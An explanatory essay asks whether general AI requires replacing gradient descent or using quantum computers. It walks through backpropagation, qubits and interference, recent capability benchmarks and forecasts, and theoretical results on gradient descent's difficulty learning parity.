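# Does general AI require a replacement for gradient descent, or quantum hardware?

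## How gradient descent and quantum computers work, and what "needed" means

Almost every leading AI model today is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings. Developers find good settings by gradient descent. A computer measures how badly the network does on examples, changes every setting a little in the direction that reduces the error fastest, and repeats this many times. All the arithmetic runs on ordinary digital chips. Researchers disagree about whether this approach can produce general AI (AGI), a system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can, at least as well as they do.

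Some doubters think the learning method is the obstacle. Gradient descent has trouble finding certain simple rules, models usually stop learning once their training ends, and brains seem to learn some other way. Other doubters blame the hardware and look to quantum computers, which compute with the quantum states of very small physical systems. Peter Chapman, then chief executive of the quantum-computer maker IonQ, thought general AI would probably require such machines, according to The Quantum Insider's *IonQ CEO* (2020). In *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI*, Spiropulu and Neven (2026) expect AI with quantum hardware to have "capabilities inaccessible to AI running solely on classical hardware". Neven leads Google's quantum computing group. But the physicist Chad Orzel, repeatedly asked whether AI needs quantum computers to work, replied in *Quantum Is Not the Answer to AI* (2025) that the two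 technologies have basically nothing to do with each other.

Some of this disagreement is about what "need" means. AFP's *Quantum could solve AI energy drain, says tech founder* (2026) reports a claim about electricity use. Someone could accept that claim and still think ordinary chips will reach general AI, though with higher electricity costs.

The answer also depends on what "general AI" means. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the standard at the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and proposes to measure it with the test batteries psychologists use on people. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, describes a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task humans can do. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) criticizes both definitions on the grounds that human cognition is not very general and that a focus on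 "cognitive tasks" leaves out physical ones such as walking. Those are fair objections to the word "general", but a human standard is still useful for deciding what general AI requires, because it excludes tasks that no person can do.

### Weights, loss and two steps by hand

A neural network consists of simple units that loosely resemble nerve cells. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights (or parameters), adds up the results and passes on the sum, usually after a simple non-linear step. One run of the network from input to output is called a forward pass. The loss is a number that measures how badly the network did, and training is a search for weights that make the loss small.

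Take a model with one weight, w, and a loss of (w − 3)². The best weight is obviously 3, but gradient descent uses only the slope of the loss at the current point, which is 2(w − 3). Start at w = 0. The slope there is −6, so the loss falls as w rises. The rule is to subtract the slope times a small step size, here 0.1:

- first step: 0 − 0.1 × (−6) = 0.6
- second step: the slope at 0.6 is −4.8, so 0.6 − 0.1 × (−4.8) = 1.08

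The loss has gone from 9 to 5.76 to about 3.69. Each step moves the weight a fifth of the remaining distance to 3, so it reaches about 2.68 after ten steps and then approaches 3 more and more slowly. At a step size of 1, the weight would alternate between 0 and 6 forever, and at any larger step size it would move further from 3 with every step.

When there are many weights, each has its own slope, and the list of these slopes is the gradient. *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) gives the rule as Δw = −η∇f, where w now stands for the whole list of weights, η for the step size and ∇f for the gradient of the loss f. The gradient describes the slope only at the current weights, so the method can settle in a valley that is not the deepest one. The mathematician Augustin Cauchy devised the method in 1847, and astronomers used it to calculate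 orbits (Scaruffi, 2018, *Intelligence is not Artificial*). Modern training estimates the loss at each step from a small random batch of examples. This takes far less computation than using all the data, and the noise in the estimates can help the weights escape a poor valley.

### Backpropagation and its price

The hard part is computing the gradient. The obvious way is to nudge one weight, run the network again, note how much the loss changed, put the weight back and go on to the next. This takes one forward pass to measure the original loss and one more for each weight, so a network with a billion weights would need a billion and one forward passes to take a single small step.

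Backpropagation gets the whole list in one backward sweep. Here is a very small case. An input of 1 meets a first weight of 2, which gives 2. That value meets a second weight of 3, which gives an output of 6. The target is 5, so the squared error is 1. Now go backwards:

- At the output, the loss rises at twice the error, a slope of 2.
- The second weight multiplies the value 2, so its slope is 2 × 2 = 4.
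- The value between the two weights reaches the output through a multiplier of 3, so its slope is 2 × 3 = 6.
- The first weight multiplies an input of 1, so its slope is 6 × 1 = 6.

The computer calculated the slope at the output once and used it for both weights. In a deep network, it calculates each layer's slopes from those of the layer after it in the same way. This solves the problem of credit assignment, which is to work out how much each weight contributed to an error.

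*How to Look Inside the Black Box* (Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues, 2026) sets out the theorem that if a program computes a function from a fixed stock of elementary operations, the backward method computes the entire gradient with at most a constant multiple of the work the function itself takes. That constant does not depend on the number of inputs. Baydin and colleagues give it as less than 6 and typically between 2 and 3. When they timed a physics formula with 43 variables, the backward method took about twice as long as the formula alone, while nudging took about 26 times as long. Computing all of a network's derivatives together therefore takes roughly as much work as two forward passes, whether the network has a thousand weights or a trillion.

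Any alternative has to compete with the efficiency of backpropagation. A forward pass alone produces one number, the loss. With a small multiple of that computation, backpropagation produces one slope for each weight. Gasnikov and colleagues point out that this efficiency doesn't extend to the full table of second derivatives, which records how each slope changes as each weight changes. For n weights, that table has n² entries and takes about n times as much computation as the gradient.

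Backpropagation's backward sweep uses the intermediate values of the forward pass, so the computer has to keep them in memory, which is a bottleneck in training large networks. Engineers ease it by storing only some of the values and recomputing the rest. Backpropagation also needs a program to sweep back through, so it does not apply when the loss comes from a physical measurement or from somebody else's simulation software.

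Language models usually go through two stages of training, and both normally rely on gradients. In pretraining, the model predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. The loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the word that actually comes next. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and a grader scores the attempts. A score such as "the code passed its tests" has no slope, so the usual methods follow the slope of the probability that the model gave to its own attempt, making high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Learning by trial and error therefore still normally uses gradient descent, with backpropagation distributing the grader's feedback among the weights.

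### What "replacing gradient descent" can mean

People use this phrase for at least three different changes, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

The mildest change is to compute the gradient another way. *Gradients without Backpropagation* (2022) uses a technique that computes slopes during the forward pass, without a backward pass or a stored record of intermediate results. Each run gives the slope in only one direction through the space of weights, so the exact gradient would take as many runs as there are weights. The method instead uses a noisy estimate from random directions. Evolution strategies, which score many random changes to the weights and move towards the better ones, also produce a rough estimate of which way is downhill, as do some brain-inspired methods. If one of these techniques became standard, it would replace backpropagation, but gradient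 descent would stay much the same.

A bigger change is to adjust the weights by a rule that doesn't try to follow a gradient. The classic example, which the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949, uses no loss and strengthens the connection between neurons that are active at the same time. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Neural Nets Finally Yield Clues to How Brains Learn* explains that this rule could account for some limited kinds of learning, but did far less well in large networks that had to learn from mistakes, because information about an error had no direct path to neurons deep inside the network. Genetic algorithms, another example, do score candidate solutions, but they select and breed them without calculating a slope.

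The biggest change is to learn something other than weights. Program search, for instance, looks for a short program that explains the examples. Changing one character of a working program can stop it from running, so gradient descent usually has no slope to follow and no small step to take.

There is no sharp line between learning rules that estimate a gradient and rules that ignore it. In *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024) proved that a wide class of learning rules can be written as g = −M⁻¹∇L. Here g is the change to the weights, ∇L is the gradient of the loss, and M is a symmetric positive definite matrix, which can alter lengths and angles but always leaves the step pointing downhill. If a small enough step lowers the loss, it makes an angle of less than 90 degrees with the direction of steepest descent, and for any two vectors at such an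 angle, there is a matrix M that turns one into the other. The result covers all rules that lower the loss through continuous change, and rules with separate steps as long as the steps are small and the loss is smooth. The loss can rise temporarily, provided it falls on average.

The theorem does not show that every learning rule computes a gradient. The matrix is derived from the gradient after the fact, so it doesn't help anyone run the rule without a gradient. But the theorem does weaken the popular argument that the brain does not do gradient descent. That may well be true of the plain version, but the brain could still be reducing some measure of error along a path that isn't the steepest. The theorem doesn't cover program search, because its steps are not small changes to continuous numbers.

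New optimizers improve gradient descent rather than replace it. Adam, for years the standard choice for large models, scales each weight's step according to the recent size of that weight's gradients. Muon, a newer one, takes the running average of the gradients for a whole block of weights and evens it out, so that a few strong directions do not dominate the step. Both start from a gradient computed by backpropagation.

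### Qubits, interference and measurement

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit, the basic unit of a quantum computer, can also be in a superposition, a combination of 0 and 1 in which each has a number called an amplitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantum Computing* (2006, revised 2024) writes this state as α|0⟩ + β|1⟩. Measurement gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|², and it destroys the superposition. One qubit yields at most one bit of information, however precisely α and β are set.

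Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can be negative. A standard operation, the Hadamard gate, turns a qubit that is definitely 0 into an equal superposition of 0 and 1. Measuring the qubit at that point gives a random result, like a fair coin toss. A second coin toss would be just as random, but applying the gate a second time before measuring returns the qubit to 0 with certainty. Two routes through the pair of gates lead to 1, with amplitudes of +½ and −½, and these cancel. The two routes to 0 each have an amplitude of +½, and these add up to 1. This cancelling and reinforcing is interference, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Better late than never*, calls the defining feature of quantum mechanics.

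A set of n qubits has 2ⁿ amplitudes, one for every possible string of n zeros and ones. For a thousand qubits, that is more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe, as Aaronson told Thought Economics. His Quanta Magazine article *What Makes Quantum Computing So Hard to Explain?* disputes the popular idea, based on this count, that a quantum computer tries all possible answers at once in parallel universes. Measuring a superposition of every possible answer produces one of them at random, and an ordinary computer can make a random guess for much less money. A useful quantum algorithm has to make the amplitudes for wrong answers mostly cancel, so that the right answer is likely to be measured.

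People know how to do that for some problems. Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm factors large numbers exponentially faster than any known ordinary method. Spiropulu and Neven estimate that factoring a 2,048-bit number would take trillions of years on a conventional supercomputer and hours on a quantum computer. Lov Grover's 1996 algorithm applies much more widely but gives a much smaller speedup. It finds one item among n in about √n steps, so searching a trillion items takes around a million steps. Charles Bennett and colleagues proved in 1997 that no quantum method can do better when the search has no structure to exploit. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (Swayne, 2026) reports a more general result, a November 2026 proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. It shows that exponential savings in how often a quantum algorithm must read its input require a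 problem with structure. Orzel makes the practical point that most computations lack the right structure and gain nothing from quantum hardware.

An ordinary computer can run any quantum computation. It keeps the list of amplitudes in memory and updates the list at each operation. Thirty qubits need about a billion amplitudes, which a well-equipped desktop computer can hold. Fifty need about a million times more, and each further qubit doubles the list. Aaronson is emphatic that a conventional machine can calculate everything a quantum computer can, though perhaps exponentially more slowly. Even the "perhaps" is serious. Most experts believe in the exponential gap, and nobody has proved it. So quantum hardware changes what a computation costs, and leaves the set of computable things where it was. (The physicist Roger Penrose's case about the mind is of another type, because it appeals to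 physics that no computer could simulate, quantum ones included.)

A computation that takes trillions of years is impossible for all practical purposes, so this does not settle whether general AI needs quantum hardware. It does show that a good argument for quantum hardware would have to identify intellectual work that people do and that ordinary chips cannot do with a practical amount of computing. Factoring 2,048-bit numbers does not qualify, because people cannot do it either. Spiropulu and Neven also expect that a quantum computer will almost certainly be necessary to study subjects such as dark matter and black holes. If they are right, human physicists would use quantum computers as instruments, much as they use telescopes, and an AI on ordinary chips could do the same.

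### Necessary, sufficient, cheaper, sooner

Advocates of a new method or machine may be making any of four claims for it. It is necessary if no affordable system could become general AI without it. It is sufficient if enough of it, with the data and computing power that people can supply, would produce general AI. It is more efficient if it reaches the same ability with less computing, energy or data. It brings general AI sooner if general AI would arrive later without it. One of these claims can easily be true without the others. For example, a more efficient chip that halves the cost of training may well bring general AI sooner, but it isn't necessary, because a developer with twice the budget can do without it.

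Spiropulu and Neven argue for several of these at once. Their essay predicts abilities that conventional AI cannot have, as well as savings in energy and hardware when training large networks. Researchers have proposed quantum versions of most machine-learning methods, but the essay says "we don't know yet" whether the theoretical advantages matter in practice, because the machines are still too small for a proper test. The consultancy Gartner (2026) found no peer-reviewed result that shows a quantum advantage on an AI workload in commercial use. Even the savings are therefore still a forecast, and the claim that quantum hardware is necessary is much stronger.

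Success for a rival method would not prove it necessary either. If someone built a general AI with evolution strategies and never computed a gradient by backpropagation, that would show that evolution strategies are sufficient, but not that gradient descent was bound to fail. Because backpropagation needs relatively little compute, somebody would probably soon use it to train a similar system for less money. To establish necessity, an advocate has to rule out every affordable system that lacks the new ingredient. But a single general AI trained by gradient descent on ordinary chips, at an affordable price, would refute both claims of necessity.

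Failures so far are weak evidence that new methods or hardware are needed, because the next model may succeed where the last one did not. A mathematical proof of a limit would be much stronger evidence, but it would apply only under its conditions. By the mid-1980s, Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin had proved how many steps any method must take on the hardest problems of various classes if it can use only a function's value and slope at chosen points. Methods that reached those limits followed, and specialists regarded them as unimprovable. Yet interior-point methods went on to beat them on much the same range of practical problems, as Gasnikov and colleagues recount. The proofs were still correct, but they covered only methods that treat the function as a black box, and interior-point methods use the formula inside it. Any theorem that gradient descent cannot learn something also depends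 on what information the proof allows, where the weights start, and how many steps the method gets.

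## What models trained by gradient descent on ordinary chips have achieved

In 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano coined the term "prosaic AGI" for general AI that developers could build without discovering anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. He put the chance of this at more than 10% and knew of no convincing argument that it was impossible. He cited about thirty years in which learning algorithms with plenty of data and computing power had done surprisingly well against approaches that required people to understand thinking first. He also guessed that developers would most likely train a superhuman prosaic AGI with reinforcement learning, which is now the second stage of training for the leading models.

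Laboratory leaders have since become much more confident. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI in the traditional sense. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer could perhaps stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in one training run, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on his December post. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects new ideas and thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI's help, as Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. All three work for companies that sell these models, so their confidence is not independent evidence.

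The argument is that gradient descent on ordinary chips has kept producing more capable models, and no barrier has stopped it so far, so the same methods may well reach general AI. A run of successes can't support a much stronger conclusion than that.

### Longer tasks, paid projects and mathematics

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks on which the model succeeds half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task, fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons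 of Frontier AI Models* reports a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, predicted that the record would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March one model had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the prediction much too conservative. In November 2026 *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. Cotra's prediction now looks quite good, although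 the change of tasks makes the figures hard to compare.

A model with a 27-hour horizon cannot necessarily do every job that takes a person three or four working days. METR's main tasks are self-contained problems in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with answers that a program can check. The people who set the human times are new to each project, as a new contractor would be. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and the November update included some tasks that call for judgment. METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

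OpenAI's figures for its own research are lower too. The company estimated that in October 2026 its agents completed, unaided, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at an 80% success rate, popular extrapolations of METR's trend give time horizons 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Naam is criticizing the extrapolations, which infer a horizon from a different index, so the ratios do not directly measure an error in METR's results. They are still a good reason not to treat time horizons as a forecast of office work.

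The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, using 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay in fields such as product design, architecture, animation and data analysis. An AI agent gets the same brief and files as the freelancer did, and human graders judge whether its work is at least as good. The best agent in 2025 succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had come out in September.

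Nearly six projects in ten still fail, so the models remain far from the standard of general AI. Common problems in the 2025 tests were poor quality, missing parts and damaged files. A better-trained model of the same type might avoid all of these, so the failures are not evidence against gradient descent. The best score then rose more than sixteenfold in thirteen months, and no laboratory announced a replacement for gradient descent during that time.

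Models have gone furthest beyond ordinary human ability in mathematics. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A 76,000-line version followed on November 25. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both versions with computer checks, which he described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge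 guided the approach at first, but he said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The proof makes it hard to argue that models trained by gradient descent can only repeat what people have already worked out, but it is much weaker evidence of generality. A well-educated adult cannot prove the Riemann hypothesis but can do plenty of things that Claude still gets wrong. Mathematics also suits reinforcement learning unusually well, because a program can check whether a proof is correct.

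### How developers trained these models

The leading laboratories do not publish full training recipes, but what they have disclosed fits the usual two stages, pretraining and then reinforcement learning, which Kaplan (2026) describes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He also lists ways a developer could make its pretraining loss look worse than it need be. 机器之心 reports that one of these is to change how the learning rate, the step size in gradient descent, falls towards the end of training. No leading laboratory has announced a model trained without gradient descent or on a quantum computer, so we can safely infer that gradient descent on digital chips produced the results above.

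The amount of computing is less certain. The research organization Epoch AI estimates that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, took about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations to train, the highest figure in its database. But Our World in Data notes that Epoch has no figure for about half of the notable models, including many of the newest. Kaplan writes that public estimates have typically been too high, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may be exceptions, as Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a discussion on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong.

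### Progress without a new learning method

Kaplan explains the modest totals by saying that algorithmic progress, which means getting more ability out of the same amount of computing, has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. A good replacement for gradient descent would count as algorithmic progress, but the improvements that developers have made public keep the basic step of following the gradient downhill.

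Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate two sources of these gains. They took published recipes for building and training models from 2019 to 2025, and public text collections from the same years. They trained small models on different combinations of recipe and text, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer text made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they made training about 44 times as efficient. The recipes, which ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, differed in their optimizers, starting weights and network design, but all used gradient descent.

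The largest of these models took about 10¹⁹ operations to train, a ten-millionth of the 10²⁶ in Kaplan's statement, and Patel and Han warn that careful selection of text may matter less for large models. They also think that efficiency was not the main benefit of the newer recipes, since much of the research on models went into making bigger runs possible. In a deep network, gradients can grow out of control or shrink to almost nothing as they pass backwards through the layers, which is one of many reasons large training runs can fail. Some of what a critic in 2019 might have called limits of gradient descent turned out to be engineering problems.

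The growth of reinforcement learning also made a large difference. Pretraining loss does not reflect this, because developers measure it before reinforcement learning begins. The table gives figures that 机器之心 took from the two companies' charts. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
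| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text, but o3 scored 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than either but scored 12 points below o3. Lorica attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning. The first "reasoning models", which are trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before answering, came out in September 2024. Epoch AI found that the best score on the original index has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models without this training.

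Larger pretraining runs alone may well not have led to general AI, as a critic could have said in early 2024, but developers then added another way of using gradient descent. Anyone who claims that "current methods" will fail therefore has to specify which parts of those methods they assume will stay the same.

### Possible barriers

METR assessed how much AI was accelerating AI research and development at Anthropic in October 2026. It concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI doing AI research probably caused most of the acceleration. According to the summary by Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), METR observed no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.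 METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's evaluators found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of this. It also discloses that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

Developers could also run short of text. Patel and Han point out that nobody is producing a second internet, and that sorting a fixed collection more carefully can bring only limited gains. If text written by AI models proved a poor substitute, the main source of gains in their experiment would run out. A learning method that needed much less data would then be very valuable. But they have no particular reason to expect this, and there is no sign of it in the recent figures. Anthropic's pretraining loss was 0.279 for three successive models up to February 2025. It was 0.237 for Fable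 5.2 and 0.225 for an unreleased model of November 2026, according to 机器之心.

Work that nobody can grade quickly is the more serious candidate for a barrier. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in AI progress and found it in three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answer. Its researchers warned that progress in other work may not have sped up in the same way. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt, and it may take years to find out whether somebody chose a good research direction. METR's results on judgment tasks fit this explanation.

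If the trouble is that nobody can grade a model's work quickly and reliably, replacing gradient descent would not obviously help. Evolution strategies also need a score for each random change to the weights, and program search needs examples on which to test programs. People learn judgment from slow and ambiguous feedback, so some solution exists, but it might be a better way of grading or better use of human examples rather than a replacement for gradient descent.

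Other critics think neural networks are a poor basis for general AI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) that they need too much data, transfer badly to unfamiliar situations and have no natural way to handle hierarchical structure. Models have since done much that a reader of this critique would not have expected. In any case, Marcus wanted to supplement deep learning with other techniques, and such a hybrid could still train its neural part by gradient descent.

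*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) presents a proof intended to show that finding a system that behaves like a person by learning from examples of human behavior is computationally intractable, meaning that the computing required grows far beyond any practical amount as the situations become more complex. The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy replied the same year that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about how the examples are distributed. He added that a repaired proof would have to account for the built-in tendencies of a particular learning system, which make some solutions much easier for it to find than others. If the theorem did hold for practical systems, it would apply to any method that learns from such examples, including rivals to gradient descent.

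### What researchers and forecasters expect

The best-known skeptical survey comes from a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. Its March 2025 report drew on answers from 475 people, many of them academics. About 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI. The respondents know the subject, but they could have had different reasons for doubt. A researcher who thought that models needed better memory would have given the same answer as one who wanted to abandon neural networks. The survey also came only months after the first reasoning models, so many later improvements may not count as scaling up the approaches of that time.

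Forecasts of when general AI will arrive differ by decades. The AI Futures Project, the small forecasting group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, sharply shortened its estimates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on November 10, 2026. All the update's authors think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.

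*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, reports much later dates from a panel polled that April and May. The institute asked when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Among those assuming that this happens within the century, the median expert said 2050. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, gave a median of 2047.

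The panel and the AI Futures Project forecast different milestones, and a single occupation that is hard to automate could delay the panel's by years. The panel also answered before METR's report on Anthropic and the mathematical results of the fall. That could explain part of the gap, but hardly all of its more than twenty years. The larger disagreement is probably about whether faster AI research will quickly lead to competence at everything else. The AI Futures Project's view on this relies heavily on evidence from one laboratory and from a kind of work that suits current models well.

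Neither forecast is about the training method. A date of 2027 would leave very little time to develop a replacement for gradient descent and train a leading model with it, unless AI did most of the work. Gradient descent would then have led to general AI indirectly, by producing the system that invented its replacement. A date of 2050 leaves ample time for a replacement but does not imply that one is needed. A forecaster might choose 2050 because some occupations depend on unwritten knowledge, or because money for ever larger computing centers may run out.

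## Parity: a simple rule that gradient descent struggles to learn

Several proofs show that gradient descent can fail badly at learning parity, a rule that takes one sentence to state. These proofs are the best theoretical evidence that general AI might need another learning method, because they don't depend on the mistakes of current models.

In the parity problem, the inputs are strings of d bits, each 0 or 1, and a hidden subset of the positions determines their labels. A string is labeled "odd" if it has an odd number of ones in those positions, and "even" otherwise. A learner sees random strings with their labels and has to label new ones. With 50 bits there are 2⁵⁰ possible subsets, or about 10¹⁵.

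Gaussian elimination, the usual method for solving simultaneous equations, finds the subset quickly. Let s₁ be 1 if the subset includes position 1 and 0 if it doesn't, and so on for the other positions. With three bits, three labeled strings can be enough:

- 110 is odd, so s₁ + s₂ is odd.
- 011 is odd, so s₂ + s₃ is odd.
- 111 is even, so s₁ + s₂ + s₃ is even.

Since s₁ + s₂ is odd and adding s₃ makes the total even, s₃ must be 1. Then s₂ is 0 and s₁ is 1, so the hidden subset is positions 1 and 3. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, estimate that this takes roughly d examples and d³ steps. For 50 bits, that is about 50 examples and 125,000 steps, which a laptop finishes almost instantly.

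### Why the gradient is nearly the same for every subset

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, trained a small network on this task. The network could represent every possible parity, so the right weights existed. Learning became harder as d grew, and at around 30 bits the network did no better than guessing after any reasonable training time.

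Gradient descent struggles with parity because a partly correct subset predicts no better than chance. Suppose the hidden subset has ten positions and a learner has found nine of them. Its prediction is wrong whenever the tenth bit is 1, which is half the time. More generally, the parities of any two different subsets agree on exactly half of all strings, because flipping a bit that belongs to only one subset changes one parity but not the other. The 2ᵈ parities are therefore uncorrelated with one another.

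Averaged over all inputs, the gradient depends on the target only through the target's correlations with certain quantities that the network computes. The 2ᵈ possible targets are uncorrelated with one another, so their squared correlations with any one of these quantities add up to a fixed total, and the typical correlation is close to zero. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that, for any fixed weights, the variance of the gradient across all possible hidden subsets is at most G²/2ᵈ, where G is a bound on how sharply the network's output responds to its weights. The weights still move during training, but in almost the same direction whichever subset is the right one.

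For d = 50, the variance is at most G² divided by 1.1 × 10¹⁵. The size of the useful signal is the square root of this, at most about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of G. Random error in an average over N examples shrinks like 1/√N, so detecting a signal this small takes about 10¹⁵ examples, compared with about 50 for Gaussian elimination. The theorem holds for any network design, so making the network deeper or wider doesn't help.

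The difficulty comes mostly from flat regions of the loss surface and has little to do with the risk of settling in a poor valley. In *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) studied a simplified class of models that can compute parity and proved that, under mild conditions, these models have no bad valleys. But around a half-learned parity, their loss surface becomes exponentially flatter as the number of bits grows, which leaves gradient descent almost no slope to follow.

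### Statistical queries, and why evolution strategies don't help

Similar results apply to many other learning methods. In 1993 Michael Kearns introduced the statistical-query model, in which a learner sees only averages over the data, never individual examples. For each query, the learner chooses a function of an example, with values between −1 and 1, and gets back the function's average over all the data, to within a tolerance τ. According to *A General Characterization of the Statistical Query Complexity* (2016), a tolerance of τ corresponds to about 1/τ² examples. Kearns proved that no such learner can learn parities efficiently, meaning with a number of queries and a precision that grow only as a fixed power of d.

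Each entry in the gradient is an average over examples, so gradient descent on large batches fits the model. Evolution strategies fit it too, because they learn only by comparing losses, and the loss is also an average over examples. Furman and colleagues define the limit to cover queries about average losses as well as average gradients. A random change to the weights could in principle land on the correct subset, but with 50 bits the odds are about one in 10¹⁵. Anyone who wants to replace gradient descent because of parity needs a method that makes more use of individual examples.

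Kearns studied averages because he wanted to design algorithms that tolerate noise, as Reyzin (2020) explains in *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms*. A few wrong labels hardly change an average, but a single wrong label can ruin Gaussian elimination. When a fixed fraction of the labels is wrong, nobody knows an efficient way to learn parity. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) takes it as a standard assumption that none exists, and some cryptography depends on assumptions like this one. So the gap between gradient descent and the best alternative is enormous for perfectly clean data but may vanish for noisy data, and most real data is noisy.

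### What the proofs leave open

Developers train networks on small random batches of examples, which is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, proved that SGD with one example per step can learn anything that any efficient algorithm can learn from examples, including parity. The gradient for a single example keeps details that averaging over many examples would lose. Abbe and Sandon design a network that works like a computer, with some parts that calculate and others that serve as memory. Each training step writes to that memory by changing particular weights. With the right starting weights, the network can run Gaussian elimination while SGD trains it.

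No developer would train a model this way. The starting weights contain a complete learning algorithm, and Abbe and Sandon acknowledge that there may be no practical reason to run it through SGD. Their result matters because it shows that any proof that SGD on neural networks cannot learn parity must add conditions. Their own negative result assumes that gradient descent uses full averages and that each step includes a tiny amount of random noise. Under those conditions, gradient descent fails on parity from any starting weights unless it takes exponentially many steps.

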